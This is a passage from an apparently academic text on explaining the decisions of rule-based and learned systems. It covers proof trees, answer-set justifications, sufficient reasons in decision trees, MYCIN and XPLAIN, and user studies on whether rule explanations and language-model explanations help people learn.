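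They fix the program and ask, given a database, a conclusion and some of the facts in the database, whether the conclusion has a proof tree whose support is exactly those facts. A program is recursive if a predicate can depend on itself, as `pass` does in d4. They prove that the problem is always in NP and that for some recursive programs it is NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in NP. For those programs, no known method is fast on all large databases, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Computing the program's conclusions is much easier, since the time needed grows only polynomially with the size of the data.

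The difficulty comes from the word "exactly". Running the program on a set of facts shows whether they are enough for the conclusion, but deciding whether a single proof can use all of them is harder. In an example from Calautti and colleagues, a database contains five facts: node a is accessible from the start, b, c and d are each accessible if a is, and a is accessible if both b and c are. Two of these facts are enough to show that d is accessible. But all five together also count as an explanation, because one proof derives b and c from a, uses them to derive a again, and then derives d.

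Few people would want that explanation, and ruling out such sets also makes the check easier. If a program has no negation, one can run it on the whole candidate set, then again with each fact left out in turn. The set is minimal if the conclusion follows from the whole set but not when any one fact is missing. For the robot and its 20 doors, a minimal set has 40 facts, so this takes 41 runs. One can also find a minimal set easily by starting with all the facts and going through them one at a time, removing each fact if the conclusion still follows without it. A good explanation can therefore be easy to find despite the theorem, but a complete list can still be exponentially long, as the doors show.

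Calautti and colleagues also found that the problem remains NP-complete for linear recursive programs, where each rule has at most one condition that other rules can derive. The problem becomes very easy without recursion, because the rules then allow only a limited number of proof patterns, however large the database is, and one can check whether the facts fit one of them exactly. The corridor robot's rules are not recursive, and every proof that the robot should stop uses two positions, one pair of neighbouring cells and one person.

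Restricting the proof trees does not help in the same way. Calautti and colleagues considered trees of the lowest possible height and trees in which no atom helps to prove itself, and found the same complexity for both. This is consistent with the results for Soufflé, which finds a tree of the lowest height but doesn't decide whether a given set of facts belongs to one.

They also propose unambiguous proof trees, in which an atom has the same proof wherever it occurs. Suppose c is accessible through either a or b, and a rule for d uses the atom for c twice. An ordinary proof tree can prove c through a in one place and through b in the other, so its support can include both a and b. An unambiguous tree must use the same proof of c in both places. Deciding whether a set of facts is the support of such a tree is still NP-complete for recursive programs, but the restriction allows a compact translation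 into a logical formula.

A SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true, can then find the explanations one by one. After each one, the method adds a condition that excludes it and runs the solver again. Calautti and colleagues describe their first experiments as encouraging. The user can stop after a few explanations, but the solver determines their order, so the first ones aren't necessarily the most useful.

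### What shorter explanations leave out

The simplest way to shorten an explanation is to show only one proof, but the rule for choosing that proof can hide the same kind of reason every time. For example, the robot may stop both because Ana is near and because its battery is low. The battery proof takes one step from the facts and the proof through Ana takes two, so an engine that always shows the lowest proof tree will mention only the battery whenever both reasons apply. Someone who charges the battery may then wrongly expect the robot to move. Zhao and colleagues suggest that their method could also use other measures, such as the number of nodes in a tree or the heights of the several lowest trees. Showing the several lowest trees would include Ana here, but it would not help much with a million combinations of badges and codes.

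A formula can keep all the alternatives. For the robot at the doors, it begins like this:

(badge(1) or code(1)) and (badge(2) or code(2)) and ...

Fandinno and Schulz describe one approach, why-not provenance, that writes justifications as formulas rather than graphs. Here, a formula with twenty brackets and the facts about the order of the doors represents all 1,048,576 minimal sets. A reader can see at once that losing one badge makes no difference but losing both the badge and the code for a door does. But the formula leaves out the rules and the intermediate conclusions, so it doesn't show how the robot gets from one door to the next.

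The formula is short because the choice at each door is independent of the others. If a code worked only when the robot had used a badge at the previous door, the formula would have to specify which choices go together. A Boolean circuit can sometimes keep such cases compact by reusing parts of a formula. But Zhao and colleagues point out that earlier work on circuits for Datalog offered no way to explore the result in an understandable form.

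For the lamp, the best remedy is probably to treat absences as defaults. Fandinno and Schulz note that some methods explain why an atom is absent, while others assume it. If the explanation assumes that `off(L)` is false unless something makes it true, the 1,024 explanations become one, which is that the lamp was on and nothing switched it off. Most people would want this explanation, but it leaves out that the switch is broken, which someone who needs to turn the lamp off in an emergency would want to know.

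Finally, one can summarize the log. In PyReason's customer example, five rows marked "time 0 to 4" could replace the 25 repetitive rows, if the reasons stay the same throughout. If the robot stops for Ana at times 1 and 2 and for Ben at time 3, a summary that groups rows only by conclusion would show that it stopped from time 1 to time 3, but not that the reason changed.

Summaries that count rule firings are shorter still, but they can hide exceptions. Suppose a designer reads that r2 fired 400 times in a day, always because a person was near. That sounds right for a robot in a busy corridor, but the 400 could include the faulty `stop(ana)`.

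## Rules that did not fire and conditions that did not matter

Some conditions in a rule hold only because other rules did not fire. A log of firings does not record those other rules, so even a complete log can omit the reason for a decision. It can also list conditions that made no difference to the decision.

### Why Peter gets a lens implant

Fandinno and Schulz give the example of a program that helps an ophthalmologist choose a treatment for short-sightedness. These are its rules, with shorter names for the predicates:

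```
tight_on_money  if  student, not rich_parents
practical       if  likes_sports
lens            if  short_sighted, not surgery
surgery         if  short_sighted, not tight_on_money, not lens
glasses         if  lens, not practical, not contacts
contacts        if  lens, not afraid, not long_sighted, not glasses
implant         if  lens, not glasses, not contacts
```

Here `practical` means that the patient cares about practicality, `lens` that he should have some kind of corrective lens, and `afraid` that he is afraid to touch his eyes. The patient, Peter, is a short-sighted student who likes sports and has this fear. The program recommends an implant, a lens inside the eye.

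Tracing `implant` back through the rules that fired leads to `lens` and then to the fact that Peter is short-sighted. But the rules for glasses and contact lenses also require `lens`, and the rule for surgery also requires short-sightedness, so this explanation would fit any of the four treatments. The program derived `implant` because Peter's love of sports rules out glasses, his fear rules out contact lenses, and his lack of money rules out surgery.

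The log has rows for `practical` and `tight_on_money` because the rules for both fired. However, neither atom is a condition of the rules that led to the implant. They matter only because they kept other rules from firing, so a reader who works backwards from the implant never reaches them.

### Explaining why an atom is false

Off-line justifications account for false atoms as well as true ones. Pontelli, Son and Elkhatib, who developed them, explain in *Justifications for Logic Programs under Answer Set Semantics* that a log of the solver's steps would be a poor explanation in answer set programming because it would include failed attempts and mix the steps for one atom with those for others. An off-line justification instead starts from a finished answer set, a set of atoms that the solver has accepted as a solution. It is a valid argument from the rules, but it does not describe how the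 solver found the solution.

For a true atom, the justification gives all the conditions of one rule that supports it. For a false atom, it gives a failed condition for every rule that could have made the atom true. Peter's looks like this:

```
implant: true
├── lens: true
│   ├── short_sighted: true          fact
│   └── surgery: false
│       └── tight_on_money: true
│           ├── student: true        fact
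│           └── rich_parents: false  no rule
├── glasses: false
│   └── practical: true
│       └── likes_sports: true       fact
└── contacts: false
    └── afraid: true                 fact
```

Each branch ends at a fact, an atom that no rule can derive, or an atom that the justification assumes to be false. If Peter's parents are rich, the program has two answer sets, one with surgery and one with the implant. In the second, `lens` is true because `surgery` is false, and `surgery` is false because `lens` is true. The solver had to guess one of the two, so the off-line justification marks `surgery` as assumed.

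Even in the original case, the justification could have been circular in this way, because `not lens` is also a failed condition of the surgery rule. Fandinno and Schulz note that every true atom has at least one non-circular justification, and most readers would find that one more helpful.

A second method, the LABAS justification, presents the explanation as a debate. An argument for an atom consists of the facts and negated conditions that its derivation relies on, without the steps in between. One argument attacks another if it concludes an atom that the other requires to be false. The argument for glasses attacks the argument for the implant, but the argument that Peter cares about practicality, based on his love of sports, attacks the argument for glasses. The method explains every negated condition through such attacks, except when the atom has no argument, as with `rich_parents`.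 If Peter's parents were rich, the arguments for surgery and for a lens would attack each other, and the explanation would contain a loop.

Causal justifications, at the other extreme, assume every negated condition without explaining it. For Peter, they give only the chain from short-sightedness to `lens` to `implant`. Fandinno and Schulz defend this approach with an example in which Suzy pulls a trigger and Billy dies. The shot would have failed if the gunpowder had been wet or Billy had worn a bulletproof vest. One could list hundreds of such exceptions, but few people would say that Billy died because the gunpowder was dry.

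The two examples probably differ because wet gunpowder was never a serious possibility, while glasses are an obvious alternative to an implant. If so, whether an explanation should mention an absence depends on the alternative, or foil, that the person has in mind, and the rules do not contain that information.

An extended version of causal justifications includes negated conditions but gives them a separate role. In one example, a drug in James Bond's drink paralyses him unless he has had an antidote that day, and MI6 gives him the antidote every day except holidays. On a holiday, the ordinary causal justification includes only the drug as the cause of his paralysis. The extended one also includes the holiday, as a condition that allowed the drug to work. In their 2018 survey, Fandinno and Schulz knew of no research on combining the two treatments of negation, which would let a program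 explain some absences and take others for granted.

A more recent system, xASP2, described by Alviano, Trieu and colleagues (2023) in *Explanations for Answer Set Programming*, looks for the smallest set of atoms it must assume false to explain the rest. If Peter's parents were rich, assuming `surgery` false would be enough. The resulting explanations are not circular. In the paper's main example, a program must choose a direction for each connection in a small network so that two starting points can both reach a destination. xASP2 can explain, without assuming anything, why a connection does not point the other way.

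Another system, s(CASP), works backwards from a question, as Prolog does, but it proves a negated condition instead of merely failing to prove the atom. To do this, it creates additional rules that state when an atom is false. For `glasses`, they amount to this:

```
not glasses  if  not lens
not glasses  if  practical
not glasses  if  contacts
```

The second rule applies to Peter, so the proof of `implant` includes `practical` and the fact that he likes sports. When the search returns to a question before resolving it, as it can with surgery and `lens`, s(CASP) may assume the answer if the loop passes through an even number of negations.

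### When nobody has recorded the answer

All these methods rely on negation as failure. To use Peter's program in PyReason, where glasses and the other treatments would start as unknown, the designer would need rules that make them false, such as:

```
glasses(P):[0,0]  if  practical(P)
```

This rule fires for Peter and adds a row to the log. If the rule for the implant requires `glasses(P):[0,0]`, a reader who works backwards from the implant will find that row and Peter's love of sports, the reason the log omitted before.

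Nobody has recorded whether Peter's parents are rich. The original program treats them as not rich, while PyReason treats the matter as unknown. PyReason therefore can't conclude that Peter is short of money, so it can't rule out surgery, and it recommends neither a lens nor an implant. The ophthalmologist now needs to know which missing fact would let the program reach a conclusion. The log does not show this fact, because the rules that need it did not fire.

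In the off-line justification, the entry for `rich_parents` ends in "no rule", so the ophthalmologist can see that the recommendation depends on something nobody has checked.

### Two reasons to stop

If the corridor robot's battery runs low just as it reaches Ana, the log names only the stopping rule that PyReason applies first. Written out, the battery rule is:

```
r4:  stop(R), one step later,  if  low_battery(R)
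```

Suppose the log names r2. To find out whether the robot stopped because of r2, the designer might remove that rule and run the program again. The robot still stops, because r4 applies. If the designer restores r2 and removes r4, the robot stops because of r2. By this test, neither rule made a difference, but the robot would have driven on if both had been removed. Philosophers call this overdetermination. A designer who deleted r2 because of the first result would have a robot that no longer stops for Ana when its battery is full.

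Causal justifications avoid this problem by giving every alternative. Fandinno and Schulz describe a notation in which `*` joins causes that work together, `·` stands for applying a rule, and `+` separates alternatives. The robot's stop has the value

```
((at(robot1,b) * next(b,c) * at(ana,c)) · r1 * person(ana)) · r2
   + low_battery(robot1) · r4
```

The part before the plus sign is the proof through Ana, and the part after it is the proof through the battery. A reader can see that either proof alone would have been enough.

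### Conditions that a decision did not need

Even when only one rule fires, the decision may not depend on all its conditions. Researchers identify the ones that matter by looking for a sufficient reason, a smallest set of conditions that guarantees the decision. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) calls this an abductive explanation and defines it formally.

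Let κ be the function that assigns a decision to every possible situation, and let v be the actual situation, with the value vᵢ for feature i. A set S of features guarantees the decision if

for every situation x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S, then κ(x) = κ(v)

A sufficient reason is a set of features that guarantees the decision but no longer does so if any feature is removed. Two sufficient reasons for the same decision can differ in size, because a sufficient reason must contain no superfluous features but need not be the smallest set that guarantees the decision.

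Izza and colleagues use a small decision tree that predicts whether somebody will read or skip a post. Each path through the tree corresponds to a rule:

```
1  skip  if  long
2  read  if  short, new thread
3  read  if  short, follow-up, known author
4  skip  if  short, follow-up, unknown author
```

For a short follow-up by a known author, the tree takes path 3, and a trace would list three conditions. The decision depends on a condition if leaving it out makes a path to "skip" possible. Leaving out "short" makes path 1 possible, and leaving out "known author" makes path 4 possible. Leaving out the thread condition makes neither possible, because "short" still excludes path 1 and "known author" still excludes path 4. The sufficient reason is therefore that the post is short and has a known author. The thread condition is on the path only because the tree tests the thread before the author.

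If the post starts a new thread instead, the tree takes path 2 and never tests the author. "Short" and "new thread" are a sufficient reason for the prediction "read", but so are "short" and "known author", since every short post by a known author gets that prediction. The trace contains only the first reason. Izza and colleagues therefore distinguish explanations that use only the conditions on the path from those that can use any feature of the case.

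Izza and colleagues report that decision trees "almost invariably" have paths with more conditions than the prediction requires. They found such paths in trees from several learning algorithms, in published examples from textbooks and research papers, and even in trees optimized to be small. They also prove that for some functions every decision tree has such paths, and that the number of unneeded conditions can be arbitrarily large compared with the number in the explanation. Only a very restricted class of functions has trees without unneeded conditions.

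Unneeded conditions are easy to remove from a decision tree's explanation. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020) describes a linear-time test for whether a path contains any, and a polynomial-time method for finding a sufficient reason. Izza and colleagues report that their algorithms take negligible time in practice.

The full path accurately records what the tree tested, so someone debugging the tree needs it. A doctor who wants to know which symptoms led to a diagnosis is better served by the sufficient reason because, as Izza and colleagues point out, unneeded conditions may distract from the symptoms that matter.

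They can also suggest a connection that does not exist. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2021), in *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists*, give an example that we can picture as a door. It opens for a robot that has a badge and a PIN, or a key and a code. One rule in their program then becomes:

```
open  if  badge, not pin, key, code
```

The key and the code are enough to open the door, but a reader who sees all four conditions might think the robot got through partly because it had no PIN.

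A sufficient reason can include conditions that make no difference in practice, because it must guarantee the decision for every combination of values, including combinations that never occur. If unknown authors never wrote follow-ups, for example, every short post would in practice get the prediction "read". The definition would still require "known author" or "new thread" as well, unless somebody told the program which combinations are impossible.

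### When the rules have an order

A decision list applies only the first rule whose conditions hold, like Garrido-Merchán's KeyDoor program. With the features renamed for the corridor robot, another example from Ignatiev and Marques-Silva is:

```
1  stop   if  person_near, loaded
2  drive  if  not low_battery
3  stop
```

The robot is carrying a load, a person is near and the battery is low. Rule 1 fires and stops the robot. The person and the load together are a sufficient reason for stopping, but so is the low battery alone. If rule 1 hadn't fired, the low battery would have kept rule 2 from firing, and rule 3 would have stopped the robot. A log of firings would not contain this second reason, because it comes entirely from rules that did not fire.

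Ignatiev and Marques-Silva prove that finding even one sufficient reason for a decision list is NP-hard. In a decision tree, each path lists every condition for reaching its end, so one can check the paths to other decisions one by one. In a decision list, a rule fires only if no earlier rule does, so one must check whether any situation avoids all the earlier rules at once.

Part of their proof shows how hard that can be. Take a logical formula such as

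(a or b) and (not a or c)

and write a rule that stops the robot whenever one of the brackets is false:

```
stop   if  not a, not b
stop   if  a, not c
drive
```

The robot drives exactly when the whole formula is true. A fast method for deciding whether a given decision list can ever reach its last rule would therefore also decide whether a given formula of this kind can be true. Deciding whether such a formula can be true is the standard example of an NP-complete problem.

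This result concerns the worst case. In experiments with decision lists like those people use in practice, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva found that a SAT solver was very efficient and could usually list all the explanations.

### Changing a fact and running the program again

People who ask why Peter did not get glasses want to know what would have to be different. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva define a contrastive explanation as a smallest set of features whose values one could change to get another decision. Formally, it is a minimal set Y for which

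there is a situation x with xᵢ = vᵢ for all i outside Y and κ(x) ≠ κ(v)

For the short follow-up by a known author, changing either the length or the author is enough to change the decision. Under its decision list, the robot drives only after two changes, charging the battery and removing either the person or the load.

A contrastive explanation must include at least one feature from every sufficient reason, because any reason left intact would still guarantee the old decision. In the robot's case, one sufficient reason is the battery and the other is the person together with the load, so every contrastive explanation contains the battery and either the person or the load. A program that has all the sufficient reasons can compute all the contrastive explanations, and vice versa.

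With a logic program, one can also simply edit the facts and run it again. For Peter, four such edits lead to these recommendations:

| Change to the facts | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Peter does not like sports | Glasses |
| Peter is not afraid to touch his eyes | Contact lenses |
| Peter's parents are rich | Surgery or an implant |
| Peter is not a student | Surgery or an implant |

The first two rows give direct answers to "why not glasses?" and "why not contact lenses?" The last two show that whenever the rules allow surgery, they also allow a corrective lens, so no change to Peter's circumstances would make surgery the only recommendation. The ophthalmologist may or may not have intended this.

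Why-not provenance, one of the methods that Fandinno and Schulz review, computes such edits without trial and error. It produces a formula in which each alternative specifies which facts to add, remove or leave out and which rules to keep or remove. Some alternatives are useless as explanations, such as adding `glasses` as a fact to get the program to recommend glasses. Somebody still has to decide which edits count as answers, such as those that change only facts about the patient.

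Trial and error becomes slow if several facts have to change together. When the corridor robot stops both for Ana and because its battery is low, five facts support the stop, and removing any one of them doesn't make the robot drive on. Removing two does so for four of the ten possible pairs, those that combine the low battery with one of the facts about Ana and the corridor. With hundreds of facts and several reasons for each conclusion, one would need a solver to find the right combination.

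We can also change a neural network's input and run it again, but meaningful changes are harder to make. To find out what the rule-based robot would do without Ana, we delete `at(ana,c)`. To remove her from a camera image, we have to fill in whatever is behind her, which raises the same problem as blurring a patch for a saliency map. The difference is much smaller in a simulator, where we can remove Ana and generate a new image, much as Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent in Pong invisible.

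A larger difference is what we can conclude from the result. If a network still stops the robot after the edit, we know only what it does with that one image. With the rules for reading posts, four short lines were enough to prove that the thread makes no difference to any short post by a known author. The definition of a sufficient reason applies to networks too, but a proof would have to cover every possible image.

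Even with explicit rules, a new run changes only what the program derives from the edited fact. If Peter left university, he might also have less time for sports. Removing `student` alone gives a choice between surgery and an implant, but removing `likes_sports` as well gives a choice between surgery and glasses. No rule connects studying with sports, so the person asking has to decide which situation they mean.

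## Whether people understand traces and can rely on the rules

A person can know every rule behind a decision, including those that did not fire, and still not know whether the rules are right. The builders of medical expert systems ran into this problem in the 1970s. Later researchers tested whether rule-based explanations help people, and found that some make people perform worse.

### What MYCIN could answer

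MYCIN was a program that advised doctors on treating infections, using rules that came from medical experts. It worked backwards from its goals, as Prolog does, and asked the doctor for facts along the way. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues argue that experts and non-experts are more likely to accept such a program if it can explain its actions. A doctor could therefore type WHY to learn why MYCIN needed a fact, and could ask afterwards HOW it had reached a conclusion.

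Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, prints part of a consultation about a patient with meningitis. MYCIN asks whether the patient is a "compromised host", meaning someone whose defences against infection are weak. Three rules led to this question, here in shortened form:

```
343  not immunosuppressed      if  not compromised_host
395  not on_steroids           if  not immunosuppressed
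543  E. coli (0.4), Klebsiella (0.2) or Pseudomonas
     if  meningitis, only circumstantial evidence, bacterial, on_steroids
```

The first WHY brings up rule 343, the second rule 395, and the third rule 543, which helps to identify the bacteria. The doctor then answers that the patient is not a compromised host, so rules 343 and 395 fire and rule 543 cannot. When the doctor later asks whether MYCIN considered steroids, it replies that the fourth condition of rule 543 was already false. MYCIN could therefore explain why this rule did not fire, which a plain log of firings can't show.

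However, MYCIN could explain itself only in terms of its rules and goals. For example, it could not explain why it asked about one thing before another. It tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them. Each rule's author chose the order of its conditions, but the program contained no record of the reason.

The numbers were also hard to interpret. Clancey explains that numbers like the 0.4 for E. coli, which looks like a probability, generally mixed probability with costs and benefits. A high number could mean that a cause was likely or that it was important to consider in choosing a treatment, and someone reading the rule could not tell which.

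### Why young children should not get tetracycline

Clancey built a program called GUIDON to teach medical students using MYCIN's rules. One of these rules is that patients under 8 should not get the antibiotic tetracycline. In Clancey (1993), *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, he recalls that he knew what all the words in this rule meant but could not understand why it was correct.

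MYCIN's rule against giving tetracycline to young children exists because the drug builds up in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. The program could show the rule and the patient's age, but it did not contain this reason, and it would have given the same advice if the rule had been entered by mistake.

The missing reason matters most when following the rule could cause serious harm. For example, a six-year-old may have a life-threatening infection that no other available drug will treat. A doctor who knows that the rule is meant to prevent stained teeth can decide that the child's life matters more. With only the rule and a trace, the doctor can't tell whether breaking the rule would stain the child's teeth or be fatal.

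Clancey found that doctors very often could not explain why the rules they followed were correct, or answered slowly and tentatively, so the experts had not simply forgotten to write their reasons down. The steps between tetracycline and blackened teeth are the same for every child, so neither a doctor nor a program has to go through them each time.

It is also unclear how much of the reason behind a rule a program should contain. Clancey notes that explaining how the drug builds up in bone soon leads to the theory of chemical bonds. He argues that people are satisfied once an explanation reaches something familiar. Most stop at the blackened teeth because the harm is obvious.

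A familiar explanation can be wrong. Medical students learned to associate low glucose in the fluid around the brain and spinal cord with bacterial meningitis by imagining bacteria eating the glucose. Biologists have since discredited this account, although the association holds and the image still helps students remember it. So helping someone apply a rule correctly is weak evidence that an explanation is true.

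Clancey also found rule conditions included for nonmedical reasons. One rule requires the patient to be over 17 and an alcoholic. The age condition only stops MYCIN from asking whether a child is an alcoholic, but a trace would list the two conditions side by side.

To produce better explanations, he wrote a program that linked the conditions of MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis to the usual stages of an infection. For a rule that links alcoholism to Diplococcus bacteria, the program explained that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and weakens the patient's defences.

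Adding these stages to the rules would not always work, because doctors often can't observe how bacteria entered the body and instead infer it from the diagnosis. Clancey concludes that a causal account is useful for checking a diagnosis but does not guide the reasoning that leads to it. A good justification may therefore include steps that a faithful trace must leave out because the program never computed them.

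### A program that keeps its reasons

Swartout (1981), in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, tried to preserve the reasons behind a program by having a computer write it. He worked on the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, which helped doctors choose doses of a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. In 1979, he had medical students and fellows use an early version and ask questions aloud. The program could answer some of their questions about its methods. Other questions, such as why it recommended reducing a dose temporarily, required a justification, and Swartout had to answer those himself.

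The early version generated its explanations from its code and a trace of each run. For a patient with myxedema, a thyroid condition, the trace included a step that set a dose factor to 0.67. Three nearby steps only updated the program's internal lists. They accurately showed what the program did, but Swartout expected them to confuse doctors.

His new system, XPLAIN, starts from a model of causes and effects and a set of general treatment principles. In the model, low potassium and too much digitalis each make it more likely that other parts of the heart will take over from its natural pacemaker, which can cause a dangerous rhythm. One principle is that if a finding and a drug can cause the same danger, the program should reduce the drug's dose when the finding is present.

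XPLAIN searches the causal model for everything that fits this principle. It finds low potassium and high calcium, writes a step for each, and stores the link between the step, the principle and the causes. When a doctor asks why the program needs the potassium level, it can use this link to explain the danger. XPLAIN also marks steps that only keep records, so it can leave them out of explanations for doctors.

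The corridor robot could have such a record too. Suppose the designer chose a distance of one cell because the robot can always brake within that distance. If XPLAIN had generated r2 from that fact and a principle about avoiding collisions, a person could find out why the distance is one cell and not three. If the robot later carried heavier loads and needed two cells to brake, the designer could also see which rule to change.

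But somebody has to supply the causal model, and the program can't justify the statements in it. A mistake in the model produces a faulty rule with a convincing reason. Swartout's sample explanation also gives a reason for reducing the dose but none for the size of the reduction.

Clancey later doubted that one objective justification was enough. In his 1993 notes, he argues that people can give many reasons for or against a rule as circumstances change, and that a record of reasons should include what was wrong with the previous version. For the robot, the record might include that under the previous rule it stopped three cells away and spent most of the day standing still. He also writes that he should have asked students to find cases that MYCIN got wrong and explain why it failed.

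### What the names contribute

Swartout points out that explanations generated from code use the programmer's names, so these have to stand for concepts that users know. To see how much depends on them, replace `near` with `p42` and `person` with `p17` in the robot's program:

```
r1:  p42(R,P)  if  at(R,X), next(X,Y), at(P,Y)
r2:  stop(R), one step later,  if  p42(R,P), p17(P)
```

With the fact `p17(ana)`, the program still derives `stop(robot1)` in the same two steps, and the proof tree has the same shape. But the trace now lists `p42(robot1,ana)` and `p17(ana)` as the reasons, so a reader can no longer tell that the robot stopped for a person. The engine only checked that the symbol in the fact matched the symbol in the rule, and did not use the meaning of "person".

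A reader can still work out what `p42` means, because r1 defines it in terms of positions and neighbouring cells. But no rule defines `p17`, so if the facts contain `p17(ana)` and `p17(ben)` but not `p17(box1)`, it could mean "is a person", "can move" or "works here". A proof can't show which meaning is right, because it would be equally valid under all three.

A misleading name can be worse than a meaningless one. If the designer had called the predicate `obstacle`, a reader of the trace would expect the robot to stop for a pallet as well. Even an accurate name may not be enough. When the digitalis program asked whether a patient's "renal function" was stable, one user did not know how to answer, because the patient's kidney function was abnormal but no longer changing.

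Learning systems add to the problem when they invent predicates. One such system, MIPlain, learned to win at noughts and crosses. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, print its program, which includes these rules for the player with the crosses:

```
win_2(A,B)  if  move(A,B), win_2_1(B)
win_2_1(A)  if  number_of_pairs(A,x,2), number_of_pairs(A,o,0)
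```

MIPlain invented the predicate `win_2_1`, whose name indicates only its place in the program. Its definition uses `number_of_pairs`, where a pair is two marks of the same kind in a line whose third square is empty. A person who reads the definition may recognize a familiar trick in which X threatens to complete two lines and O threatens none, so O can block only one of them. The reader can recognize it because people chose the name `number_of_pairs` and explained it, and would have nothing to start from if that name were a code too.

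A program can also have too few predicates. MYCIN had a rule that went directly from a low white blood cell count to three kinds of bacteria. Clancey explains the connection by adding the concepts in between, such as a weakened immune system, which MYCIN did not need for its conclusion.

### Explanations that help and explanations that harm

Saulières lists 54 works on learning policies whose form makes them readable, but a policy's form does not show whether people understand it. In 1988, the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed a stricter standard. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) explains that a weak learner only improves its predictions, a strong learner also expresses what it has learned in symbols, and an ultra-strong learner communicates it to people. The test for the last is whether people can use what was communicated correctly.

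Ai, Muggleton and colleagues measure the effect of an explanation as

E = C_explained − C_alone

C_alone is the average accuracy on new problems of people who learned from examples alone, and C_explained is that of people who also received the explanation. The explanation helps if the difference E = C_explained − C_alone is positive and harms if it is negative. In 2018, Muggleton and others reported the first positive result. People became better at classifying new examples after they saw a logic program that a machine had learned from examples.

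Ai and colleagues then looked for harm. They disguised noughts and crosses as the Island Game, in which a player wins by controlling three territories that are on the same island or have the same resource. Participants first chose moves in 15 positions, then practised on nine and finally faced another 15. During practice, everybody saw the correct answers, but half also received explanations in words and pictures based on MIPlain's rules. The main comparison involved 58 people recruited online, 29 in each group:

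| Moves needed to win | Rules in the explanation | Effect of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | None found |
| 2 | 2 | Better results (p = 0.028) |
| 3 | 7 | Worse results (p = 0.005) |

They account for these results with a "cognitive window" that has two limits. One is on how many possible programs a learner can search through. If there are m templates for rules, p predicates and at most j conditions per rule, they put the number of programs with n rules at

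mⁿ × p^((1 + j) × n)

Four templates, two predicates and two conditions give 1,024 possible programs with two rules, about a million with four, and about 34 billion with seven. The estimated limit was two rules for the online participants and four for a group of students, so seven was too many for both.

The other limit is that applying an explanation must take less effort than solving the problem without it. Effort is estimated by counting the symbols a person would have to process. The explanation for a one-move win is to find a move that wins, which saves no effort. For a two-move win, counting pairs is easier than thinking through the opponent's replies.

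This theory fits the results, but the results are not an independent test of it, because Ai and colleagues estimated the limits of two and four rules from written answers in the same experiment. The main comparison also left out people whose first scores were unusually high or low. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses showed no consistent effect, perhaps because adults already knew the game and the explanations overwhelmed the schoolchildren. A trial of the Island Game had only nine students in the analysis, two of whom had learned without explanations.

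The explanations also did little to help people describe the strategy. In a separate group of 30 online participants, those who had received explanations gave 37 descriptions of two-move wins, of which 2 were good, compared with 1 of 33 from the others.

The robot's proof tree uses two rules, which would fit within the window, but most proofs in large programs would not. However, the participants had to remember a strategy and apply it to new positions. Someone investigating why the robot stopped can keep the trace on the screen and take as long as they need, so a seven-rule proof may do less harm there. The trials also did not test whether people can spot a wrong rule. Ai and colleagues cite research suggesting that people may rely too heavily on explanations even when the system is inaccurate.

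A long explanation may work better when split into small steps. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) applies the cognitive window to lessons that build on each other. In that study, explanations given in sequence helped people rediscover merge sort, a method for putting a list in order.

### Rules in a language model's prose

The explanations in the Island Game came from hand-written templates. A template for r2 might be "[R] stopped because [P], a person, was in the next cell", with the names taken from the trace. Filling in a template adds no new claims, but somebody has to write the templates for each new program. Templates can also become outdated, a problem Swartout noticed with all prepared text. If the designer changed r2 so that the robot stopped for anything that moves, this template would describe a rolling cart as a person.

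A language model can write the text directly from the program. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, tested whether such text helps people learn. Their participants had to find the one faulty gate in an electrical circuit by choosing the most informative first test. A good test divides the possible faults into two groups of similar size. If the smaller group contains a share p of them, the test provides

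H(p) = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. With eight possible faults, a test that separates four from four provides 1 bit, while one that separates one from seven provides about 0.54.

A learning system produced logic programs for this task. Two language models trained on code then described the programs in plain English, and another model combined their descriptions into an explanation. Language models scored the results for qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy, depth and level of detail, and human experts chose the final texts from the highest-scoring ones.

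Of the 144 people in the analysis, 40 learned without explanations, 62 received the language models' text and 42 received short explanations written by experts. Afterwards, all of them chose tests for circuits, looked for a blockage in a system of water pipes, and searched for a number in an ordered list. The groups did not differ significantly in any of the three tasks (p = 0.32, 0.85 and 0.41), though with groups of this size the study could have missed a small benefit.

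Among the 56 people who had done well on their first problem, those given the experts' text did better on circuits than the other two groups. Those given the language models' text did no better than those learning alone. Ai, Langer and colleagues suggest that the models' text was too long and complex for the task, whereas the experts concentrated on the central rule. This is plausible, but they looked at several subgroups after finding no effect in the main comparison, and the texts differed in more than length. Both groups with explanations also saw parts of the circuits highlighted, unlike the third group, so the highlighting may partly explain why people given the experts' text did better than those learning alone.

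The language models' scores did not predict any of this. The models scored their own kind of text higher than the templates from earlier studies, including those that had helped people with two-move wins in the Island Game. A designer who relied on such scores might replace a short, effective explanation with a longer, ineffective one.

In the same experiment, when predicates had anonymous names, a single model's direct explanations scored lower than those from the full procedure. Yet two of the three texts the experts chose came from programs with anonymous names. The models had the predicates' definitions to work from, as a reader does with `p42`, and for these two texts they also had a general description of circuits. For a predicate like `p17`, which no rule defines, a model would have to guess the meaning from context, and its text might present the guess as fact.

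Even with the definitions available, high-scoring texts did not always explain the rules correctly. For one of the three teaching tasks, several ignored the structure of the circuit, which Ai, Langer and colleagues call a critical error. The experts caught it before the trial. The study gives no error rate, and newer models may make this mistake less often.

Other additions are harder to catch because they sound right. Given the robot's trace, a language model might write that the robot stopped because Ana was in the next cell and it had to avoid injuring her. The trace shows that the robot stopped because Ana was there, but neither the trace nor the rules state a purpose. The designer may have written r2 so that people could take parcels from the robot, not to keep them safe. To catch such a claim, a person has to compare each part of the explanation with the trace and the rules, and treat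 anything without a match as the model's own addition.
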